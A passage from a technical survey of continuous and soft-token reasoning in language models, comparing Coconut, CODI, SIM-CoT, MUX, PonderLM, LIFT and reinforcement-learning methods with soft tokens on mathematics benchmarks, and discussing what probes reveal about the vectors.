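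Fahes and colleagues got a much worse result from Coconut when they used it with Gemma2-2B as a baseline for Soft Teacher Forcing. They started from a model that scored 44.70% on GSM8K after ordinary supervised training on written solutions. Accuracy fell to 26.03% after the first stage of the curriculum, 19.36% after the second and 13.59% after the third. A model trained on answers alone scored 14.00%. Coconut also did worse than answer-only training on the other three mathematics datasets. When the team passed the fed-back vectors through the output layer, the most likely tokens were usually repeats of the marker that comes just before the answer.

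Model size is probably not the only reason for this collapse. Hao and colleagues trained on 385,620 examples whose steps were bare equations. Fahes and colleagues had 7,473 examples with solutions written in sentences, and they cut each solution into equal thirds regardless of where a step ended. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) report results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model which suggest that the wording matters a lot. Coconut scored 45.3% after training on equations but 24.2% after training on sentences, compared with 30.9% for answer-only training.

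### Why the training is difficult

Training on written reasoning takes a single pass per example, but Coconut needs $n+1$ passes for $n$ vectors because each vector is the input to the next pass. Coconut stores activations to avoid recomputing earlier positions, but the passes still have to run one after another.

The gradient also has to travel back through the whole chain. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so with six vectors the path from the answer back to the start of the first pass can run through 84 layers. Gradients tend to shrink or explode over such distances, and training requires keeping the activations from every pass in memory. This gradient is the only training signal the vectors get, since the loss applies only to the text after them.

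The inputs also differ from anything in the model's pretraining, and each one depends on the ones before it, so the drift grows with the length of the chain. Fahes and colleagues argue that continuous reasoning therefore has to be short to work at all. They also tried training without the long chain by replacing the solution's tokens with hidden states, all taken from a single pass over the true solution. The resulting model scored 21.00% on GSM8K and 0.92% on MATH. Removing the chain from training was not enough, although the model still had to generate its own inputs at inference.

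### CODI and SIM-CoT

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the curriculum with a teacher. As Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe it, one model plays both parts. As teacher it writes out the reasoning $c$ and the answer $y$ to a question $x$, and as student it reasons in vectors $z$ and writes only the answer. Training minimises a combination of three losses:

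$$-\log p(c, y \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, z) \;+\; D(a_{\text{student}}, a_{\text{teacher}})$$

$D$ measures the difference between the student's and the teacher's internal activations at the colon just before the answer, so the student is trained to match the teacher's internal state at that point. This target is far more detailed than the answer alone, but the individual vectors still have no targets.

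SIM-CoT (Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives them one. It keeps CODI's three losses and adds a decoder, a second model that has to reconstruct the $k$-th written step $c_k$ from the $k$-th vector:

$$-\sum_k \log p_{\text{decoder}}(c_k \mid z_k)$$

The main model doesn't need the decoder when it runs, but researchers can use it to translate the vectors back into text.

Suleymanzade and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K, taking some of the figures from earlier papers. The methods they ran themselves used six vectors per problem:

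| Model and training data | Answer only | Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | MUX | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1% | 34.1% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1% | 24.9% | 34.1% | 30.9% | 37.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 1B, equations | 30.9% | 45.3% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 1B, sentences | 30.9% | 24.2% | 47.9% | 28.4% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
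| Llama 3B, equations | 38.3% | – | 60.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B, equations | 39.5% | – | 61.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

CODI almost matched written reasoning on GPT-2. With equations as training data, it was 6 points behind on the smallest Llama and nearly 11 behind on the larger two, which have three and eight billion parameters. SIM-CoT narrowed the gap on all three Llama models, by 3 points on the largest. Both methods did better than written reasoning for the larger two models on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems from outside the training data. These larger models had only one training run each.

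SIM-CoT seems to depend heavily on the losses it inherits. When Suleymanzade and colleagues removed activation matching but kept the decoder, the one-billion-parameter Llama scored 31.6%, hardly better than with answer-only training. SIM-CoT also did badly on this model when the reasoning steps in the training data were written as sentences, perhaps because a long sentence is harder to reconstruct from a single vector.

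Their own method, MUX, drops the decoder. Each vector, passed through the output layer, has to predict all the tokens of its step, with weights that fall by a tenth from one position to the next. For the step "12 − 2 = 10", the target is about 24% on *12*, 22% on the minus sign, 20% on *2*, 18% on the equals sign and 16% on *10*. The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens, which an even blend would lose. Only the target is a mixture of tokens, because the model still feeds its hidden states back as input. In an experiment that varied how many of the six vectors had such targets, accuracy rose from 32.7% with none to 48.2% with all six. This supports the idea that vectors need their own supervision. MUX's lead over the other methods comes from its own authors' tests.

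The same paper tested a way to avoid the long sequence of passes. The system starts with 24 vectors and refines them all together three times. Trained this way on sentences, MUX scored 57.2% with the one-billion-parameter Llama, four points above written reasoning.

In a paper mainly about whether monitors can detect a model's use of hints, Ferreira and colleagues ran the published CODI and SIM-CoT models on GSM8K, where they scored 55.5% and 56.1%. They also trained models of the same size on commonsense questions. CODI scored 66.4% and SIM-CoT 64.4%, both ahead of written reasoning at 62.9%, but the model that answered without any reasoning did best, at 68.3%, so the lead over written reasoning means little on this task.

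### Pondering during pretraining

If hidden states and blends work badly because pretrained models have never met them, the obvious remedy is to include them in pretraining. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *PonderLM*, do this with soft tokens. At each position, the system turns the model's next-token prediction into a soft token, adds it to the position's original input and runs the model again. After $s$ such rounds the input is

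$$\tilde e_i = e_{x_i} + \sum_{j=1}^{s} E\,p_i^{(j)},$$

where $p_i^{(j)}$ is the prediction from the $j$-th pass. The default is three rounds, followed by a final pass that makes the actual prediction. Because the method adds vectors instead of averaging them, the total weight is 4, and the input is four times a soft token.

In one example, the largest model is given the text "The longest river in the world is the". Its first pass gives *river* 60% and *Nile* 4%. By the last pass, *Nile* has 54%.

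Unlike Coconut, PonderLM feeds each prediction back at the same position, so all positions can be processed in parallel and training takes four passes over a text, whatever its length. Each average includes only the 100 most likely tokens, because using the full vocabulary barely changed the results. *DiscoLoop* (2026) similarly found that the 128 most likely tokens cover nearly all of the probability. It also compares PonderLM with other models pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

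Zeng and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the design and data of Pythia, an existing family of models. They estimate from fitted curves that a pondering model with 2.55 billion parameters matches the loss of the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and that a one-billion-parameter version needs 59% less text than its Pythia counterpart.

These savings don't extend to compute, because every token takes four passes. Four passes through 2.55 billion parameters take about as much compute as one pass through 10.2 billion, roughly 48% more than for the model it matches. Training on 59% less text with four times the compute per token takes about 64% more compute in total. The 2.8-billion-parameter version uses nearly as much compute per token as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and they average 60.4% and 60.5% on nine benchmarks. Pondering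 therefore gave similar performance for similar compute with less than a quarter of the parameters, which is useful where memory is scarce.

The paper's one direct comparison at equal compute used models of 70 million parameters. The pondering model had a consistently lower loss than an ordinary model trained on the same data four times. But a model that small soon gains little from more training, so a larger ordinary model trained with the same compute would have been a harder test.

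The team also compared different ways of spending the extra passes at this size. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 16.95, where lower is better:

| What the model does with extra computation | 3 extra steps | 6 extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Processes "pause" tokens | 16.53 | 16.55 |
| Feeds back the hidden state | 15.64 | 15.30 |
| Repeats its stack of layers | 15.33 | 15.18 |
| Feeds back averaged embeddings | 14.16 | 13.56 |

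Averaged embeddings worked best by a wide margin, and three steps with them beat six steps with any alternative. Even so, the follow-up *PonderLM-2* feeds back the last hidden state, which the model produces as an extra input before it predicts each token. Another follow-up, *AdaPonderLM* (2026), tries to reduce computation by letting the model stop early on some tokens. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, it matched PonderLM's loss, but the average number of passes fell only from 4 to between 3.7 and 3.8.

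### Mixing in concepts

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCoMix, which mixes in concepts instead of tokens. The concepts come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. People can often recognise what a feature stands for. CoCoMix trains a new model to predict both the next token and these features. The model then combines the predicted features into a vector and inserts it between the hidden states of the tokens.

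The CoCoMix paper reports that models trained with the method learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with ordinary pretraining or distillation from another model, and that the benefit required both predicting the concepts and inserting them. The paper also claims that the method makes a model easier to inspect and steer, because people can read the predicted concepts and change them. Reading the concepts gives only a partial view, since the ordinary hidden states beside them also carry information. Changing a concept is more informative, because it shows whether the concept affects what the model writes.

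### Soft tokens from a teacher

LIFT, the method that Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, propose, passes soft tokens from one position to the next without giving up parallel training. Each input combines a token $x_i$ with the distribution $s_i$ that predicted it:

$$\tilde e_i = e_{x_i} + F(e_{x_i},\, E\,s_i)$$

$F$ is a small learned network. During most of pretraining, $s_i$ comes from a second, already trained model that reads the same text, so all the distributions are available in advance. The new model also learns to imitate these distributions, and it uses its own instead in the last tenth of training. At inference, it takes its own predictions as input alongside the tokens it generates.

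In a small experiment that shows what the feedback adds, two-layer models had to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. A transformer of fixed depth is thought to be unable to do this for long series. An ordinary transformer was reliable only up to six shuffles and got 3% right at twelve. LIFT used this transformer as its teacher and still solved every twelve-shuffle problem, presumably because it could update a fed-back result one shuffle at a time, but it failed on series longer than those in training. Each order was a single token, so a model could have used the same strategy with hard tokens by writing down the order after every shuffle.

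The team then pretrained language models with up to one billion parameters. For the largest, the results were:

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 107 billion | 18.81 | 52.5% | 35.0 |
| LIFT with feedback switched off | 107 billion | 19.62 | 51.2% | 32.9 |
| Ordinary, distilled from the teacher | 107 billion | 19.40 | 52.0% | 34.8 |
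| Ordinary, same text | 107 billion | 19.79 | 50.5% | 32.9 |
| Ordinary, same compute | 152 billion | 19.17 | 51.6% | 34.8 |

LIFT outperformed the ordinary model even at equal compute, though by less than when both were trained on the same amount of text. Each figure comes from a single training run. Distillation without any feedback achieved about 40% of the improvement in perplexity. The compute budget includes the teacher's passes over the text but not the teacher's own training, which used twice as much text as LIFT's. The comparison is therefore fair only for a developer who already has a suitable teacher.

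In a separate test with 135-million-parameter models and different data, Tirosh and colleagues compared LIFT with two methods that feed back hidden states and approximate the sequential process with repeated parallel passes. At equal compute, LIFT and the ordinary transformer had nearly the same perplexity, 18.04 and 18.02, while the hidden-state methods did worse, at 18.58 and 19.92. Because of their extra passes, the hidden-state methods trained on less text than the ordinary transformer, but the better of the two still trained on more than LIFT, 17.8 billion tokens against 16.2 billion.

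## Reinforcement learning with soft reasoning tokens

Most methods for teaching a model to reason in vectors need written solutions to imitate, but reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check. It has let models train on hundreds of soft reasoning steps, compared with about six in Coconut. In the most detailed comparison, models trained this way roughly matched those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt, solved more problems over 32 attempts, and their performance on unrelated tests changed less. However, they generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary words. The benefits seem to come mostly from the noise added in training rather than from blending tokens.

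### Why trial and error needs randomness

In this kind of training, the model attempts the same question many times and a program scores each final answer. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The simplest version, Reinforce, moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_g A_g\, \nabla \log \pi(\text{attempt}_g),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an attempt. The *advantage* $A_g$ is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at that question. Butt and colleagues give 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the requested format and 0 otherwise. If four attempts score 100, 10, 10 and 0, their advantages are 93.3, −26.7, −26.7 and −40. Most of the later methods use GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.

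Ordinary text suits this procedure because each token is a random draw with a known probability. A plain soft token has no such probability to raise, because the question and the earlier inputs completely determine it. Every attempt at a question therefore contains the same reasoning, and only the final answer can vary. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) names this lack of exploration as an obstacle to combining soft reasoning with GRPO. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which describes training a model to reason about chess in vectors, adds that the GRPO gradient then reaches only the words after the vectors.

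Deterministic reasoning is differentiable, so training could instead backpropagate the error through every step. Doing so would bring back the long gradient path and heavy memory use that limited Coconut.

### Gaussian noise on the input

Butt and colleagues make soft reasoning random by adding noise to each soft token:

$$\tilde e_t = E\,p_{t-1} + \sigma\,\epsilon_t$$

Each coordinate of $\epsilon_t$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The input now has a probability density, whose logarithm is

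$$\log \pi(\tilde e_t \mid \tilde e_1, \dots, \tilde e_{t-1}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde e_t - E\,p_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Summing this over the reasoning steps and adding the log probability of the answer gives the quantity that Reinforce uses. Training moves each predicted blend towards the noisy point that the model received if the attempt was good, and away from it if the attempt was bad.

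In the drinks example, the blend of 0.6 *tea*, 0.3 *coffee* and 0.1 *water* was at (2.2, 1.4). If noise moves it to (2.6, 1.3), roughly towards *coffee* at (5, 1), and the attempt succeeds, the gradient raises the score of *coffee* and lowers the scores of the other two.

Training treats the recorded noisy inputs as fixed data, so no gradient has to pass from one reasoning step back through the earlier ones. The network can score all the steps in parallel, as in teacher forcing. Storing a probability distribution for each step and adding the noise creates little overhead.

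### Three ways to train and six ways to run

The team compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Temperature | Noise | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.0 | None | One randomly sampled token |
| Soft | 0.5 | Yes | A blend of tokens, plus noise |
| Fuzzy | 0.0001 | Yes | Almost exactly the likeliest token, plus noise |

The noise was about a third as large as a typical embedding. Fuzzy training is a useful control because it keeps the noise but removes nearly all of the blending.

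They trained Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH. They ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, for up to 4,000 steps per run. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of two questions. Reasoning could last up to 128 tokens on GSM8K and 512 on MATH and DeepScaleR.

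They then ran every model with hard, soft and fuzzy reasoning tokens, using a greedy and a random version of each. For soft and fuzzy tokens, the greedy version leaves out the noise. Soft reasoning contains no words, so the system tracks the most likely token at each step and stops when these tokens spell "The final answer is:".

### One attempt and thirty-two

These are greedy scores on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with all models reasoning in hard tokens:

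| Model and training data | Original model | Hard | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 34.6% | 42.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0% | 49.6% | 46.5% | 44.7% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4% | 20.2% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 54.7% |

The other tests were GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Averaged over all three tests and all five combinations, hard training scored 46.9%, fuzzy 49.8% and soft 48.7%. Butt and colleagues describe this as parity, but the results differed by training set. Soft training scored higher than hard training in all six comparisons after training on GSM8K, but lower in all nine after training on MATH or DeepScaleR, by an average of 3.4 points. Fuzzy training scored lower than hard training in eight of those nine, by an average of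 1.4 points.

Soft training did better at pass@32. On MATH-500, with random sampling of hard tokens:

| Model and training data | Original model | Hard | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 82.0% | 72.4% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 82.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 82.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 45.4% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
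| Qwen 3B, MATH | 81.0% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The average over all fifteen comparisons was 70.3% for hard training, 78.9% for fuzzy and 79.2% for soft. The original models averaged 76.7%, so most of the advantage of fuzzy and soft training comes from keeping variety that hard training lost. Reinforcement learning on correct answers often reduces variety because it concentrates probability on the solutions that already work.

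The variety also comes with lower accuracy per attempt. When Llama 3B trained on MATH and then sampled its reasoning at random, it got an average of 47.8% of MATH-500 attempts right after hard training and 38.9% after soft training. The team used a single sampling temperature for hard tokens. A hard-trained model might recover some of its lost variety at a higher temperature, and a soft-trained one might be more accurate at a lower one.

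### Soft-trained models reason best in words

The full grid for Llama 3B, trained on MATH and tested on MATH-500, shows how little the soft modes help when the model runs. Where a cell has two figures, they are pass@1 and pass@32:

| How the model reasons | Hard training | Fuzzy training | Soft training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, greedy | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| Hard, sampled | 47.9 / 78.7 | 37.5 / 81.5 | 39.1 / 82.2 |
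| Fuzzy, no noise | 49.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| Fuzzy, with noise | 47.0 / 76.5 | 46.9 / 79.7 | 43.4 / 79.3 |
| Soft, no noise | 48.1 | 45.6 | 43.2 |
| Soft, with noise | 46.8 / 76.3 | 44.8 / 79.9 | 42.0 / 80.2 |

Training with soft tokens did not make the model better at using them. When run on soft tokens, the soft-trained model scored about five points below the hard-trained one. It also did slightly worse on soft tokens than on hard ones. Soft Teacher Forcing also got better results with hard tokens at run time. For soft-trained models, switching from sampled hard tokens to noisy soft ones lowered pass@32 in all fifteen comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points. A developer can therefore train a model with soft tokens and deploy it with hard ones, so that people can read its reasoning.

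A second team did not find the gain in variety. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, trained three models with this method as a baseline and compared it with ordinary GRPO over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | Soft tokens, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | Soft tokens, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 43.3% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6% | 30.5% | 62.7% | 54.8% |
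| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 55.1% |

If these soft-trained models also reasoned in soft tokens when tested, the 3.4-point drop from soft-token reasoning could explain part of the shortfall. The tests also used a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, which makes samples less varied. Either way, the advantage at pass@32 seems to depend on the details of training and sampling.

### Likelihoods on unrelated tests

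Training on mathematics can damage a model's other abilities. Butt and colleagues checked this on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Accuracy barely changed under any kind of training. They also measured the average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more probable. The largest differences were on ARC:

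| Model and training data | Original model | Hard | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 2.86 | 3.16 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 2.86 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 2.86 | 3.18 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.82 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 4.67 | 5.62 | 4.74 | 5.49 |

A rise from 2.86 to 3.19 means the typical probability of each token in the correct answer fell by about 28%. Soft training mostly prevented this on the Llama models but not on Qwen, where the figure also varied widely between seeds. Fuzzy training prevented it on both. On HellaSwag, no kind of training changed the figure by more than 0.05. On MMLU, only Qwen's figure changed much, rising from 1.19 to 1.51 with hard training, 1.33 with soft and 1.21 with fuzzy.

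The meaning of the lost likelihood is less clear. On ARC, Llama 3B's accuracy rose slightly after hard training, from 72.8% to between 73.5% and 74.0%, even though the correct answers became less probable. Accuracy depends on how the options rank against each other, while likelihood compares the answer with everything else the model might write. If training made the model more likely to begin with several lines of working, every short answer would become less probable, even with no loss of scientific knowledge.

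### A collapse on harder problems

Llama 8B solved 82.6% of GSM8K before further training. Hard training on GSM8K left that score almost unchanged, at 81.2%, but cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.4% to 20.2% and on OlympiadBench from 19.6% to 3.8%. Pass@32 on OlympiadBench also fell, from 52.6% to 16.4%, so extra attempts didn't make up for the loss. Soft and fuzzy training kept accuracy on both harder tests close to the original model's and raised pass@32 by three to four points.

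All three seeds gave similar results. Llama 3B had a milder drop after hard training on GSM8K, from 17.9% to 10.6% on OlympiadBench. The collapsed model kept its accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, so the damage seems specific to harder mathematics problems. One possible cause is the limit of 128 reasoning tokens in GSM8K training, which could teach a model to write solutions too short for competition problems. But soft and fuzzy training had the same limit, so it could only be part of the explanation.

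This is evidence that noisy training transfers better from easy to hard mathematics. It doesn't measure robustness to reworded questions, planted errors or deliberate attacks.

### Entropy and confidence

The team also measured the entropy of the next-token prediction at each position in the reasoning. For the original Llama models, entropy stayed low with greedy decoding, but with random sampling at temperature 1 it rose sharply as the text went on. The original Qwen model didn't show this rise.

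Soft and fuzzy training left these entropy profiles roughly unchanged. After hard training, entropy under random sampling was much lower, and its profile resembled the original model's profile under greedy decoding. Butt and colleagues suggest that hard training makes the model overconfident, which would fit the lower pass@32, the worse likelihoods and the collapse.

Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, though, and the paper doesn't report calibration error. Hard training on MATH raised Llama 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 under random sampling from 25.2% to 47.8%. A model that is right more often should be more certain, so some of the fall in entropy may be justified. The original model's high entropy may also be partly a fault, if its output becomes incoherent after a few unlikely tokens.

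Certainty about the next token also differs from certainty about the answer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLaR*, sampled eight attempts per GSM8K question from a one-billion-parameter Llama trained with their soft-token method. The most likely token had a probability above 97% throughout the reasoning, even in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They call this overconfidence, but a model that has started subtracting 2 from 12 should give a probability near 100% to the tokens that follow, even if subtraction was the wrong choice.

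They also found higher entropy in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, especially in the middle of the reasoning. The two measures can differ because entropy also depends on how probability is spread among the unlikely tokens. If the top token has 97% of the probability, the entropy is 0.13 nats when one other token has the remaining 3%, and 0.27 nats when a hundred tokens share it equally.

### Fuzzy tokens as a control

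Butt and colleagues' results give almost no sign that blending candidate tokens helps the model learn. If blending were the source of the benefits, soft training should clearly beat fuzzy training, but the two are within about a point of each other on average at both pass@1 and pass@32. Fuzzy training also avoided the collapse on Llama 8B just as well, and it preserved likelihoods better on Qwen.

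The noise level mattered little within a wide range. With fuzzy training on GSM8K, Llama 3B scored 75.5%, 76.7% and 78.1% on that test when the noise was 0.1, 0.33 and 1 times the typical size of an embedding. At three times that size, the score fell to 65.4%, below the original model's.

However, fuzzy and hard training differ in how they choose tokens as well as in the noise. Hard training samples tokens at temperature 1, so it directly changes the distribution that the pass@32 test later samples from. Fuzzy training always follows the most likely token, so it rarely produces the unusual text where the original Llama's entropy rises. It could preserve the original entropy profile simply because it barely changes the model's behaviour on such text.

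Fuzzy reasoning steps should also produce very little gradient. At a temperature of 0.0001, a token that scores just 0.01 above the next gets $e^{100}$ times its weight, so a small change in the scores has virtually no effect on the input. Most of the learning must then come from rare near-ties or from the final answer, which trains in the usual way. This could explain why fuzzy training changes the model less. The training loss had no penalty for moving away from the original model, although GRPO usually includes one. Hard training with this penalty would show whether noise preserves behaviour better than the penalty does.

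### Gumbel noise on the probabilities

*SofT-GRPO* adds the noise before the blending. It perturbs each candidate's log probability with Gumbel noise $\epsilon_i$ and records the result, $g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$. The blend then uses the Gumbel-Softmax weights that Wu and colleagues had applied to untrained models. To score a recorded step under the updated model, training subtracts the new log probability and asks how likely the implied noise would be:

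$$\log \pi(g) = \sum_i \big[-n_i - \exp(-n_i)\big], \qquad n_i = g_i - \log p_i$$

Suppose *coffee* had a probability of 0.3 and received noise of 1.2. If the updated model gives it a probability of 0.4, the implied noise is only 0.91, which is more typical, so *coffee*'s term rises from −1.50 to −1.31. After a successful attempt, training therefore raises the probabilities of tokens that the noise had promoted. Each step can adjust several tokens, whereas ordinary GRPO credits only the one it sampled. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) uses the same calculation.

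The models also reason in soft tokens at inference. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, *SofT-GRPO* beat ordinary GRPO by 0.13 points at pass@1 and 2.19 points at pass@32. About 0.6 points of the pass@32 gain come from variety that GRPO had lost compared with the original models. When the GRPO-trained models also reason in soft tokens at inference, the pass@32 gap falls to 1.3 points.

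The paper reports a much larger lead over Butt and colleagues' method, 5.5 points at pass@32 on MATH-500 and 2.5 on GSM8K, but it compares against their soft-reasoning scores. With hard reasoning, their soft-trained Llama 3B scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and 98.0% on GSM8K, compared with 83.4% and 97.7% for *SofT-GRPO*. A separate test with Gaussian noise went badly, but the noise was added to the probabilities rather than the embeddings.

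Blending again seems to contribute little. With the noise from the earlier drinks example and the paper's Gumbel temperature of 0.1, the input is 98% *coffee* and 2% *tea*. Raising the temperature to 0.25 caused training to collapse, which the team attributes to inputs too far from ordinary embeddings. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) likewise attributes instability to the method's unconstrained exploration.

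The number of candidate tokens that receive noise also matters. When Butt and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the scores of the whole vocabulary, the model didn't learn, but limiting the noise to the top five tokens brought some improvement. *The Weight of Silence* reports that Gumbel noise over about 150,000 tokens produced incoherent output, so it keeps only the top 20. It then feeds back a single real token and uses the soft distribution only to compute gradients, so its method uses noise without mixing tokens.

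Zhou and colleagues use the noisy weights $z_k$ as a soft label and maximise

$$A \sum_k z_k \log p_k$$

at each reasoning step. With Qwen2.5-7B, this beat GRPO by 1.8 points at pass@1 and 2.0 at pass@32. Luo and colleagues use the same objective but raise the Gumbel temperature when the model is uncertain. This makes the input more blended but doesn't change which token leads. The adjustment is probably small too: if the top token has over 97%, their uncertainty signal is at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

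### Averaging several sampled tokens

*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* gets its randomness from choosing which tokens to mix. One version takes the $k$ likeliest tokens, draws random weights for them from a Dirichlet distribution and trains on one of the tokens. The other draws $k$ different tokens, usually two, weights them by their probabilities and applies the update to all of them:

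$$A \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla \log p(z_j)$$

The models reason in mixtures when they run. With ten attempts per question, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results on some of the ten tasks:

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Random weights | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6% | 57.5% | 73.8% |
| Family relationships | 43.2% | 47.0% | 55.7% |
| Graph colouring | 25.2% | 36.1% | 23.2% |
| Number sequences | 61.0% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
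| Self-reference | 30.4% | 24.5% | 16.2% |

At least one of the two versions clearly beat ordinary training on seven tasks, but both did worse on number sequences and self-reference. The team suspects that these two tasks need exact steps and that mixing tokens disturbs them. On standard mathematics tests, the gains were only 1% to 2%.

These mixtures can be less random than ordinary samples. If we draw two different tokens from the 0.6/0.3/0.1 distribution, *tea* is one of them 92% of the time, and it has the larger weight whenever it appears. An ordinary sample is *tea* 60% of the time. The team also proves that increasing $k$ brings in more distinct tokens across attempts but makes the inputs more alike, so they kept $k$ small.

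Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, draw $K$ tokens independently, so the same token can come up more than once, and average their embeddings. The log probability of a step is simply the sum over the draws:

$$\tilde e_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_{k_j}, \qquad \log \pi = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p(k_j)$$

At $K=1$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning, which serves as a control that most other studies lack. At $K=3$, when the top token has a probability of 97%, all three draws agree 91% of the time, so the input is usually a hard token. The default version weights the sampled tokens by probability, but this made little difference.

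The models reason with the same averages when they run. On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | No | 35.8% |
| Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise | No | 40.3% |
| Averaged samples | No | 40.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 37.7% |
| Averaged samples | Yes | 41.6% |

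This apparent support for mixing conflicts with Butt and colleagues' finding that soft reasoning doesn't help, but most of the gain appears before any training, and the length limit may explain much of it. Tang and colleagues stopped all responses at 4,096 tokens, which is short for these models. Raising the limit to 5,120 tokens for ordinary reasoning increased its average to 39.6%, close to that of the untrained mixtures.

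*SofT-GRPO* tested the same DeepSeek model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Ordinary reasoning scored 55.7% on AIME 2024, and untrained Gumbel mixtures scored 55.3%. Under the shorter limit, the scores were 15.7% and 20.3%, respectively. Mixtures may therefore help mainly by letting the model finish sooner, which is useful when computation is limited, rather than by improving its reasoning.

### Learning mixtures without noise

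MUX, the supervised method that Suleymanzade and colleagues developed, needs no random exploration, because the written solution provides a target for each vector. If $m_i$ is the weighted mixture of tokens in the $i$-th written step and $h_i$ the corresponding vector, training minimises

$$\text{KL}\big[m_i \,\Vert\, \text{softmax}(U h_i/\tau)\big],$$

together with the loss on the answer and, optionally, CODI's matching of internal states. It runs on hidden states, not mixtures.

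MUX beat the other vector-based methods in all 32 of the team's mathematics comparisons, and beat training on written reasoning in 15. It also beat both Coconut and written reasoning on two search problems. On the signed-sum task from Gozeten and colleagues, MUX scored 99.6%, compared with 92.8% for Coconut and 84.6% for written reasoning. On a version of the Game of 24, where the model has to decide whether a row of numbers can make 24, MUX scored 88.7%, Coconut 78.6% and written reasoning 84.3%.

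## What happens inside the network when tokens are mixed

A model can solve a search problem without searching in parallel, so high accuracy doesn't show what its vectors do. Researchers have therefore examined these models' internal states, or changed a reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. In ordinary language models, a soft token usually produces almost the same internal states as the most likely token in the mix would produce alone. Models fine-tuned with Coconut give nearly the same answers to one set of logic puzzles when researchers delete the models' vectors. The best evidence for parallel search comes from small models trained from scratch on graph problems.

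### Decodable information and used information

Information in a vector is *decodable* if an observer can recover it, for example with a probe or the logit lens. The model *uses* the information if changing it would change what the model does next. Suppose a vector encodes both 12 and 15, but later layers respond only to the 12. A probe would find both numbers, and a researcher might conclude that the model was weighing two answers, but changing the 15 would have no effect on what the model does next.

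In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) took yes/no questions that Coconut and CODI models answered inconsistently across attempts, and measured the probability of the less likely answer at each reasoning step. When the model scored both answers in its usual format, one answer dominated early. When the researchers read the same vectors through a hand-written prompt, the less likely answer kept much more probability until the last step. That answer could still be decoded from the vectors, but this doesn't show that it still played a part in the model's reasoning.

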